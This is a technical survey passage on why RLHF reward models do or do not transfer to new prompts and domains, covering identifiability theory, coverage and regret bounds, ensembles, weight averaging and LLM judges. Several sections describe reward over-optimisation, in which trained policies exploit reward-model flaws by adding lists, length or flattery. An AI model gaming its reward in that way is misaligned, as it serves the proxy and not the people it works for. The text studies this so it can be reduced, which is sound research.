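Comparing reward scores across prompts can mislead because preference training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary. Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of one post at 1.2 and 0.4, and two summaries of another post at 0.9 and 0.1. A developer who keeps only summaries scoring above 1 keeps just the first. Adding 2 to both scores for the second post would change none of the model's training predictions, but the developer would then keep both of that post's summaries too.

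This freedom does not affect best-of-n sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Nor does it affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because any amount added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out. It can matter when developers limit rewards to a fixed range, as the NVIDIA team did with its smaller reward model.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of check into a general method. They ask which other rewards would have produced exactly the same data as the true one. The data are sufficient for a given purpose if all of these rewards lead to the same result. Their analysis assumes infinite data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity they find.

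In a sequential decision problem, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. If labelers compare complete sequences and make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their comparisons can't rule out a change to the reward called potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is a function of the state. Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Because these labelers can compare sequences with different starting states, Φ must be the same at every starting state, so the data determine the total reward of each sequence up to one shared constant. In a preference pair, both responses have the same prompt, so by the same reasoning a separate constant is undetermined for each prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts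 would remove this freedom, but such comparisons are hard to make, for example between a good recipe and a good poem.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose labelers always choose the better answer and rank A above B above C. Their choices fit scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 as well as scores of 2, 0.2 and 0. An even mix of A and C averages 1 either way, so always writing B is better than the mix with the first scores and worse with the second. If the labelers' choices had Bradley–Terry noise, they would choose A over B 55% of the time with the first scores and 86% with the second, so we could infer the gap between A and B from how often they made mistakes.

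Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the size of the gaps between rewards relies heavily on the exact form of the noise in the labels and on seeing each pair many times. Real labelers don't follow the assumed noise model exactly, and most pairs get only a few labels. The data therefore support the order of a reward model's scores better than the size of the gaps between them.

### Rewards that transfer between environments

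Researchers studied a version of the transfer problem in inverse reinforcement learning before anyone trained reward models on summaries. In this setting, an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Researchers hope an agent can use this reward in new surroundings, where copying the expert's movements would fail.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward transfer in a small simulated maze. In training, the agent had to go around a wall on the left to reach its goal, and in the test it had to go around on the right. A reward for each step along the expert's route and a reward for being at the goal both explain the expert's behaviour, but only the goal reward still works when that route is blocked.

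They proved that a learned reward of the second kind works under any dynamics, meaning any rules for what each action leads to, if these conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The algorithm can only learn rewards of that form.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's optimal behaviour in the training environment.
- The training dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.

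Only their state-only method consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. In another test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. When trained with the learned reward, the robot found a new way to crawl and scored 130.3. It scored 315.5 when trained with the true reward, and −58.8 when it used a policy that had learned to imitate the expert in the original body. The learned reward therefore transferred far better than the imitated behaviour, but still led to much lower performance than the true reward.

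Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when no transfer is needed. On a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1839.8.

Text generation doesn't meet the linking condition. If a state is the text written so far, its only predecessor is the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they differ in nothing but their last token, so the theorem gives no guarantee for rewards learned token by token.

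Without such restrictions, the ambiguity can be severe. Suppose an action leads to state u or state v with equal probability, and both outcomes are worth 1. A reward of 11 for u and −9 for v has the same average, so an optimal expert would behave identically under either reward. If u becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the action is worth 9 under this reward instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign any values to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to a wide class of models of how experts behave, and to changes in the discount on future rewards. The result for changed dynamics requires rewards that can depend on the next state, which the conditions of Fu and colleagues exclude.

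Demonstrations from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward are enough for transfer to any dynamics, provided their own dynamics differ sufficiently. One expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the condition on the dynamics in terms of the rank of a matrix. Because demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect them in the environments that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

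For a reward model that scores text, the dynamics never change, because choosing a token always adds that token, so only the texts that occur can differ. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for this kind of change if the new environment has very different reachable states. The learned reward then depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some rules that fit the data over others.

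### Several criteria can fit the same pairs

Suppose the longer answer wins in 90% of the training pairs. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer will be 90% accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. If the longer answer wins only 40% of the time in the new data, the model will be 40% accurate there. Now suppose that labelers in both datasets choose the better answer 90% of the time, regardless of length. A second reward model that always prefers the better answer will be 90% accurate on both datasets. The usual held-out test can't distinguish the two models.

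More training data from the same source wouldn't help in this example. If the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to length, the length rule can match 90% of their choices only if the longer answer really is better in every training pair. The two models therefore agree on all of those pairs.

If the labelers made no mistakes, the short answer would be better in one training pair in ten, and a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain 1,000 counterexamples to the length rule. Whether a reward model learns from them depends on how the developers train it and which language model they start from.

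*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, where bullet points are correlated with good answers in one domain but are irrelevant to abstract mathematical proofs. It also proves that, for any finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of the criteria predicts better than a constant. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof constructs a reward uncorrelated with every criterion, and people's preferences may be nothing like that.

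Another of their theorems shows that a linear reward model with only relevant features has lower error than one with some spurious features. But "spurious" here means almost uncorrelated with the true reward, so the theorem doesn't cover the harder case of a feature that predicts quality well in training but not later.

This problem is called underspecification, and it accounts for some of the stranger experimental results. Reward models for questions about pictures ranked held-out answers almost as well when they weren't shown the pictures, and models in GENIES often chose correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. In both cases, the training pairs did little to distinguish the intended criterion from an easier one. However, the theory doesn't predict which of the available criteria a reward model will learn.

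### How training error limits error on new data

A simple bound applies when the training data include every case that occurs in the new data. Let p(z) be the probability of case z in the training source, q(z) its probability in the target, and e(z) the chance that the reward model gets it wrong. If no case is more than C times as common in the target as in training, then

target error = Σ q(z) e(z) ≤ C · Σ p(z) e(z) = C × training error

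Training error here means error on new pairs from the training source, since a model can memorise the pairs it trained on. The labels must also follow the same rule in the training source and the target. With a training error of 5% and C = 4, the target error is at most 20%.

For pairwise comparisons, the bound gives no useful information once it reaches 50%, because random guessing is wrong half the time. At realistic error rates, a small C is enough to reach that point. After the rough correction for noisy labels, the 6.7B summary reward model was wrong on about 16% to 19% of Reddit pairs, so C = 3 already allows an error of about 50%. The bound is also useless if the target contains cases that never occur in training, because C is then infinite. News articles don't appear on a relationship forum, so the bound can't explain why the transfer from Reddit to news worked.

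It is more useful for best-of-n sampling, where C has a known limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that the method returns a response y:

πₙ(y | x) = Fⁿ − Gⁿ

F is the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The original probability of y is F − G, and its probability under best-of-n is Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Since neither F nor G exceeds 1, Fⁿ − Gⁿ is at most n(F − G), so best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was originally.

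Suppose a reward model misjudges 1% of responses. If each selected response is the best of n = 16, the bound limits misjudged responses to 16% of those selected. The exact worst case is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%, which occurs when the misjudged responses all have the highest scores. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, their share stays at 1%. At n = 100 the bound reaches 100% and is useless, but the exact formula still limits the share to 63%. When each response in a pair is the best of 16, the pair can become up to 16², or 256, times as common as before selection.

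Beirami and colleagues also show that the widely used formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a language model has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the model almost never writes the same one twice, as is usual with long answers.

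Best-of-n sampling makes a response at most n times as common, but the limit for reinforcement learning is less simple. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy makes a response at most e^(R/β) times as common, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. If R is 3 and β is 0.1, the limit is about 10 trillion.

### A small average error can still cost a lot

Reward models are usually used to find good responses, so their error rate matters less than the quality of the responses they lead to. Regret is the difference in true reward between a good comparison policy and the policy the developer ends up with.

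Suppose 98% of a language model's answers have a true value between 0.4 and 0.6, 1% are excellent answers worth 1, and 1% are terrible answers worth 0. A reward model scores the ordinary answers perfectly but swaps the scores of the excellent and terrible ones. Its average squared error is only 0.02, and it ranks about 96% of random pairs correctly. Yet best-of-n with a large n will almost always return a terrible answer. Its regret compared with writing only excellent answers is close to the maximum of 1. Sampling one answer without the reward model would have been better.

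A different way of choosing responses can't completely solve this problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues measure coverage as

C* = the average of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over responses y from π*

where π* is the comparison policy and π₀ the starting policy. They prove that, for any method of choosing responses with a reward model, there are cases in which the regret is at least

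¼ √(C* ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. If the comparison policy writes only the best 1% of what the starting policy writes, C* is 100. An average squared error of 0.01 can then cost 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This shows what can happen with a given average error, but many reward models with the same error will do better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the most precise measure, so their bounds may be too pessimistic. They also prove that best-of-n can achieve the best possible regret under a strict form of coverage if the developer chooses n well, but that it gets worse when n is too large. In an experiment on school maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, as the theory predicts.

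### Two bounds from 2026

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective that developers measure with a learned reward and the true objective. Their bound is the sum of three errors:

| Error | Size of the term | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Shrinks with the number of prompts and of responses to each | Evaluate on more prompts and responses |
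| Reward shift | Coverage factor × √(average squared error of the reward model in training) | Improve the reward model or collect pairs closer to the policy's outputs |
| KL clipping | β × the average amount that clipping removes | Raise the clipping limit, which increases the sampling error |

The sampling term is the easiest to reduce. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1 and a clipping limit of 5, it is about 0.14 at 95% confidence. With 100,000 prompts, it falls to 0.014.

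Developers often clip the log ratio in the KL penalty so that a few extreme responses don't dominate it, but the policy then optimises a slightly different objective. If the KL coefficient is 0.1, the limit is 5 and 1% of responses have a log ratio of 25, clipping changes the objective by 0.1 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.02.

The reward-shift term bears most directly on transfer. Its coverage factor is the square root of the average squared ratio q/p over the training distribution. This factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor, so a prompt shift multiplies the damage a response shift can do.

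For best-of-n, the response factor is at most n/√(2n − 1), which follows from the distribution of ranks used earlier to derive the KL formula. For n = 16, this is about 2.9. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average squared error is 0.01, the reward-shift term is then 0.29. At n = 200 the term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound gives no information.

The bound is usually much weaker for reinforcement learning. Suppose training changes token probabilities only slightly, so that the average squared ratio is 1.05 per token. Over 200 tokens this multiplies to about 17,000, which makes the response factor about 130. The same reward model would then have a reward-shift term 13 times the whole scale.

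*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve it.

The analysis assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. It also assumes feature coverage, meaning that responses to the training prompts vary in almost every way that matters for new prompts, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For example, if the responses to each training prompt are all equally polite, the reward model can't learn the weight on politeness from them. A new prompt whose responses differ in politeness would then violate the coverage assumption.

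This result is less relevant to transfer than its title suggests, because the policy trains on true rewards instead of a reward model's scores, and new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. With stochastic gradient ascent, the method closest to ordinary training, the guarantee requires about n⁴ steps to match the 1/√n rate, where n is the number of prompts. That is a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. The experiments are simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions.

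### Do language models meet the assumptions?

| Assumption | Which results need it | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward is the same in training and use | All the coverage and regret bounds | Only if the standard for judging answers stays the same |
| Every prompt in use could have occurred in training | The simple coverage bound and the reward-shift bound | Often not, when the kind of text changes |
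| The starting policy could have written every response | The simple coverage bound and the reward-shift bound | Usually, but some responses may be astronomically unlikely |
| The reward model has a small average squared error against the true reward | The regret and reward-shift bounds, if they are to be useful | Unknown, because pairwise labels don't reveal the true reward |
| The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features | The 1/√n bound | Roughly, if developers train only a scoring layer; training the whole model changes the features |
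| True rewards are available in training | The 1/√n bound | Yes for answers a program can check, but not for most tasks that need a reward model |
| Training covers nearly all relevant features | The 1/√n bound | Unknown for new kinds of task |

The assumption about average squared error is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still have a large squared error if it uses a different zero point for each prompt. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't observe this error from pairwise labels. Developers can measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, but they can't use that accuracy directly in the bound.

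### Which experimental results the theory explains

Coverage helps explain why transfer can work better in one direction. Suppose one dataset is 90% ordinary chat and 10% safety questions, while another is all ordinary chat. If a reward model is trained on the mixed dataset and tested on the chat dataset, no kind of prompt is more than 1.11 times as common in testing as in training. In the other direction, the ratio for safety questions is infinite, because the chat dataset has none. Transfer from HH-RLHF to Chatbot Arena likewise worked much better than the reverse, although the real datasets differ in many other ways.

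Multiplying the prompt and response factors also fits the earlier explanation of why unfamiliar prompts did more harm in NVIDIA's training runs than in tests on fixed summaries. Only the prompt factor grows when the summaries are fixed, but in training both factors grow and their effects multiply.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling much better than those of PPO. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as common as under the original policy, so average accuracy remains fairly informative, while PPO has no such limit. But coverage doesn't explain why reward models that shared a base model with the policy worked better.

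Good transfer to distant domains is the most important result these bounds don't explain. Training on Python programming transferred to US history, and training on steps in maths solutions transferred to chemistry. Hardly any of the target cases could have occurred in training, so C is infinite or very large and the bounds allow any result.

The bounds also don't predict how much a few target examples will help. In GENIES, about six examples among 650 greatly reduced one kind of mistake. Making 10% of the examples favour longer answers failed to correct a preference for shorter ones, even though coverage was about ten times better. Presumably the model could learn the intended criterion more easily in the first case, a difference the coverage factor doesn't measure.

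Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the distant transfers. A language model may represent a correct program and a correct answer to a history question in partly similar ways, so the shift could be small in the model's internal features even though the texts have almost nothing in common. This is still a conjecture, though it is close to the idea of feature coverage and to the explanation LeVine and colleagues gave for the good results on translated summaries. Researchers could test it by measuring how well the training pairs cover the target in a language model's internal representations, then using that measure alone to predict accuracy on many new domains before running the reward models.

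## Methods meant to make reward models transfer better

If pretrained representations explain why reward models sometimes transfer to distant subjects, fine-tuning that damages those representations should make transfer worse. One method is meant to limit this damage. Other methods combine several reward models so that some of their errors cancel, change the training pairs, or have a language model write out its reasoning before judging.

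### Preserving the pretrained representations

The scoring layer of an explicit reward model usually starts with random values. Early in training, the corrections that flow back through this layer can distort features the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer alongside the scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden representation, and training minimises

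loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The simplest text-generation loss raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair, so the representation has to remain useful for writing text as well as scoring it. The loss is derived from a problem in which a reward model is trained against a policy that is itself trained to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Under certain assumptions, this problem reduces to the ordinary reward loss plus text-generation losses. In practice, the method loosens the link between the two layers, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

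They trained Gemma-2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of public preference data, and tested it on two other sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench set has human judgements of chatbot answers. In each cell of this table, the first accuracy is for 400,000 training pairs and the second for 40,000:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (held out) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
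|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new scoring layer | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| Added text-generation loss | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the text-generation loss added 1.1 points on held-out data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. These gains are probably too uneven to come only from a general improvement in the reward model. Training on 40,000 pairs with this loss also gave better results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench than training on 400,000 pairs without it.

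Fine-tuning the whole model on 400,000 pairs, rather than keeping it frozen, raised accuracy by 8.3 points on held-out data but by only 1.7 on MT-Bench. This suggests that most of the model's ability to judge MT-Bench answers came from pretraining.

The results on *RewardBench* are less consistent. With Mistral-7B, the best version of the method trained on 400,000 pairs raised the average from 76.3% to 79.5%. With Gemma-2B, the default version left accuracy on reasoning unchanged at about 65%, while label smoothing, a simple penalty on overconfident predictions, raised it to 77.4%. One variant trained on 40,000 pairs scored 61.7%, below the 64.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. Preserving the representation also doesn't protect against every unfamiliar input. GRM-Llama3-8B, which comes from the same project, did badly on the enciphered prompts in *reWordBench*.

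Yang and colleagues also optimised against their reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to provide the true scores. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the chosen responses gained about 1.5 points of gold score with their 7B reward model and 0.5 with the ordinary one. But the gold model had been trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and the prompts came from there too, so this experiment tests the reward models on new responses but not on new prompts or new standards for judging them.

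### Using disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If only one of them overrates it, the others may reveal the mistake. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same pairs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

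score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score a bad response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all score a better one 2.3. The bad response has a mean of 2.6, so averaging picks it. Its lowest score is 1.9, and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is about 1.88. Both are below 2.3, so using either the lowest score or the penalised score picks the better response.

The researchers followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

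In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it unless they were combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

### Why the members share errors

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. If all five models in the example had scored the bad response 5.0, the variance would have been zero and every rule would have picked that response.

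A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part common to all members and a part of its own, and the parts are independent. For k members, the variance of the error in the average score is

shared variance + individual variance / k

If the two parts are equally large, an ensemble of five members reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more members can't reduce it by more than half in total.

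Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors if they are built from the same pretrained language model. They start with the same internal features, so if those features barely distinguish a thorough answer from a long one, all the models will tend to confuse the two. They are also trained on the same preference pairs, including any in which labelers favored an answer for its length.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of sharing a pretrained base model. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly identical in-distribution accuracy. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

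When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. A model's choices also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining than from models that didn't. Because the preference pairs were the same, this is direct evidence that some of the error comes from pretraining.

An ensemble should therefore work better if its members have different pretraining, and this is what the researchers found. For Reddit posts, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share some of their errors. When the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference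 data, the ensemble with separate pretraining again did better on summaries. On dialogue, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat a single model.

Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality made summaries twice as long. Training for factual accuracy made them short and removed their numbers, since a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. All the members rewarded these changes, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data, where a heavily trained policy ends up.

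Preference training leaves each ensemble member's zero point arbitrary, which causes a further problem when the ensemble uses the lowest score. If one member scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the lowest score will always come from that member, and the ensemble will act as a single reward model for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every member towards a similar zero point.

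Five full reward models take about five times as much compute to run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared language model and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. The gold model that gave these scores was a larger version of the same language model, OPT, so the scores may have missed errors common to that family. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that ensembles whose members had their own LoRA parameters resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles whose members differed only in their scoring layers.

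### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the extra running cost by averaging the models themselves. They fine-tune several reward models with slightly different settings, then average each parameter across them:

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the parameters of reward models produces a single model of the ordinary size. This can scramble a feature that two networks store in different places, but networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough to avoid the problem. When the researchers mixed the parameters of two such reward models, the mixture's accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs was at least the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions.

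Averaging parameters also seems to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Each training run memorises mislabelled pairs in its own way, and averaging weakens what only one run has learned while keeping what they share. Ramé and colleagues report that an ordinary ensemble, which averages scores, keeps the memorised mistakes.

In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic measure of preference. Averaging more models, up to ten, improved the results and delayed but did not prevent the collapse of the true score.

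Weight averaging needs models that share their pretraining, but in the experiments with T5, ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. A developer therefore can't combine this method's low compute requirements with the most useful source of diversity. Ramé and colleagues add diversity in other ways, such as starting the reward models from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging also preserves features that every run learns, even wrong ones such as a preference for longer summaries.

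### Larger and more varied preference data

More training data might fix errors that combining similar models cannot. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured their loss on test sets outside the training data as the number of training pairs grew. On adversarial tests, which check whether a model can spot flawed responses, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. Tests with objectively correct answers showed the same trend, though on the harder ones it appeared only with larger models.

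On other tests, more data didn't reduce the loss at any size. Preference shift is one possible explanation, since more pairs labelled by one group of judges can't reveal another group's preferences. The scaling experiment by Aouad and colleagues couldn't show this effect because a single gold model labelled all their comparisons.

Two generations of a released model suggest something similar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes scaling up preference data that people and language models curate together. The second-generation reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B beat the first by 11 points on *RewardBench 2*, whose prompts mostly have one right answer, but by only 3.3 points on *RMGAP*, where the answer depends on what the user wants. The two benchmarks use different scales, though, and the developers may have changed more than the data.

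More data also helps less when a method already transfers well. Training on ten times as many pairs raised the ordinary Mistral-7B model's RewardBench average by 8.1 points, from 68.2% to 76.3%. When the text-generation loss was added, the gain was only 1.2 points, from 78.3% to 79.5%. Much of the benefit of the extra data may therefore have come from preventing damage to the pretrained features rather than from teaching the model new preferences.

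### Breaking spurious features

A developer who knows which spurious feature a reward model relies on can add training pairs in which the response with that feature is worse. Suppose the longer response wins in 90 of 100 training pairs. If the developer adds 80 pairs in which the shorter response wins, the longer one wins in 90 of 180, so length alone no longer predicts the label.

The number of such pairs needed varies a lot. In GENIES, a handful of examples corrected one habit, but 10% of the training set was not enough to correct a preference for shorter answers. The shorter answer was still right nine times out of ten, so training did little to reduce the model's reliance on length.

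Another approach gives more weight in training to pairs where relying on a shortcut leads to the wrong choice. Li and colleagues did this for reward models that judge answers about images, and got one of the largest improvements from any of these methods. They needed a second model that could use only the shortcut, which they built easily by removing the images. It would be harder to build a model that relies only on an answer's confident tone.

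Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. If length no longer raises the score but developers let the policy move as far from its starting point as before, the policy can use that freedom to add lists or flattery instead. Two earlier results fit this argument. The text-only models for images stayed accurate after Li and colleagues balanced answer lengths, and correcting for length in DPO-style training did not prevent over-optimisation.

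### Writing criteria before judging

A fixed reward model has to apply what it learned from old pairs to every new prompt. A language model used as a judge can first write down what a good answer to this particular prompt would need. *CARMO*, the method of Gupta and colleagues, has two such steps. A strong language model lists criteria for the prompt, then scores the response on each one and combines the scores:

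total = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ its weight. One of their examples is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to like bullet points might favour a superficial outline. Criteria such as depth of explanation and logical flow should favour an essay.

The reported improvement on RewardBench is 2.1% over earlier judges used without task-specific training. The method is a better way of prompting a strong language model, but it provides little evidence about transfer, because the judge did not learn its standard from one dataset before being tested on another. In a smaller version, Llama 2 models learn to imitate GPT-4's criteria and scores. Those models learn from a particular set of prompts, so they could lose accuracy on new kinds of prompt, like any other reward model.

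The judge may not apply the written criteria. A language model biased towards lists could give a list a high score for "clarity" and still appear to follow its own criteria. But a developer can read the criteria, check whether they suit the prompt, and change them if the standard changes.

### Looking up evidence

Some answers are hard to judge without outside information, even with good criteria. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to call search tools, read the results and then choose between two long answers. To make training pairs, they had a language model write a question from a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better, which gave them 27,000 pairs without human labels.

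The 7-billion-parameter version was right on 91.3% of test questions made in the same way. RM-R1, a judge that has the same base model but reasons without tools, was right on 54.2%. Further training on the new pairs, still without tools, raised RM-R1's accuracy to 68.0%, so training on similar data was enough to close more than a third of the 37-point gap.

These labels record how an answer was produced, which is not quite the same as how good it is. On medical questions, two strong general models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the labelled answer only 33% and 36% of the time. Either they usually preferred the answer written without the document, or many of their outputs contained no valid choice. A judge trained on such pairs could partly learn to recognise text based on a source document, which would help much less elsewhere.

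The researchers also tested on RewardBench and PandaLM, two benchmarks unlike the training data. This table gives the accuracy of three judges in per cent:

| Judge | Training pairs | Average on questions like the training data | PandaLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward 7B | 27,000 | 91.3 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| RRM-7B | 420,000 | 54.3 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| RM-R1 7B | 72,000 | 54.2 | 72.7 | 68.3 |

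OpenReward's average lead over RRM-7B shrinks from 37 points to 0.4, and RRM-7B is ahead on RewardBench. OpenReward still did well to match RRM-7B with far fewer training pairs. The lead over RM-R1 is larger but less certain, because Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, report 86.3% for a version of RM-R1 on the safety, maths and code parts of RewardBench. The two teams tested different selections of questions, and perhaps ran the model differently.

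### Learning from several specialists

Su and colleagues studied how to train one judge for several subjects. The usual method mixes pairs from all the subjects and rewards the judge when its final verdict is correct. The judge gets no feedback on which part of its reasoning was right, and progress in one subject can undo progress in another.

Their alternative first trains separate judges for maths, code and safety. A student judge then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for that subject evaluates each token. The signal for a token is roughly

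log q(token) − log p(token)

where q is the probability the specialist gives it and p the student's probability. A positive value makes the token more likely in future. The researchers also balance the weight of the three subjects, because maths would otherwise supply 63% of the tokens. In addition, they show the specialists written criteria that the student doesn't see, so that it learns to apply them without a reminder.

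These are some results, in per cent, for judges based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. RM-Bench and RMB are benchmarks for reward models.

| Test | Untrained base | Mixed training | Specialists, then student |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: maths, code and safety | 72.5 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 59.4 | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| RMB: creative writing, in pairs | not given | 67.7 | 65.0 |

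The new method improved on the base model by 8.8 points in the three training subjects and by 1.6 on chat, while mixed training made the judge slightly worse at chat than it was without training. On creative writing, the ranking of the two methods depended on the test. The mixed-training judge was ahead when comparing pairs of answers, but the new method was ahead by 5.3 points when the judges had to pick the best answer from a group.

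Transfer between the training subjects was also uneven. After training on maths alone, the judge's score rose from 86.8% to 91.6% on RewardBench's code questions but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on its safety questions. The step-level maths models showed a similar pattern, transferring well to physics and chemistry but poorly to history.

### Better transfer or a stronger base model?

A judge that writes out its reasoning may do well on a new subject because reward training taught it a standard that transfers, or because its base model could already judge that subject. Testing the base model before reward training helps separate these explanations. On RM-Bench chat, the untrained base model scored 9.4 points above chance and the trained judge scored 11.0 points above, so about 86% of the trained judge's lead over chance came from the base model.

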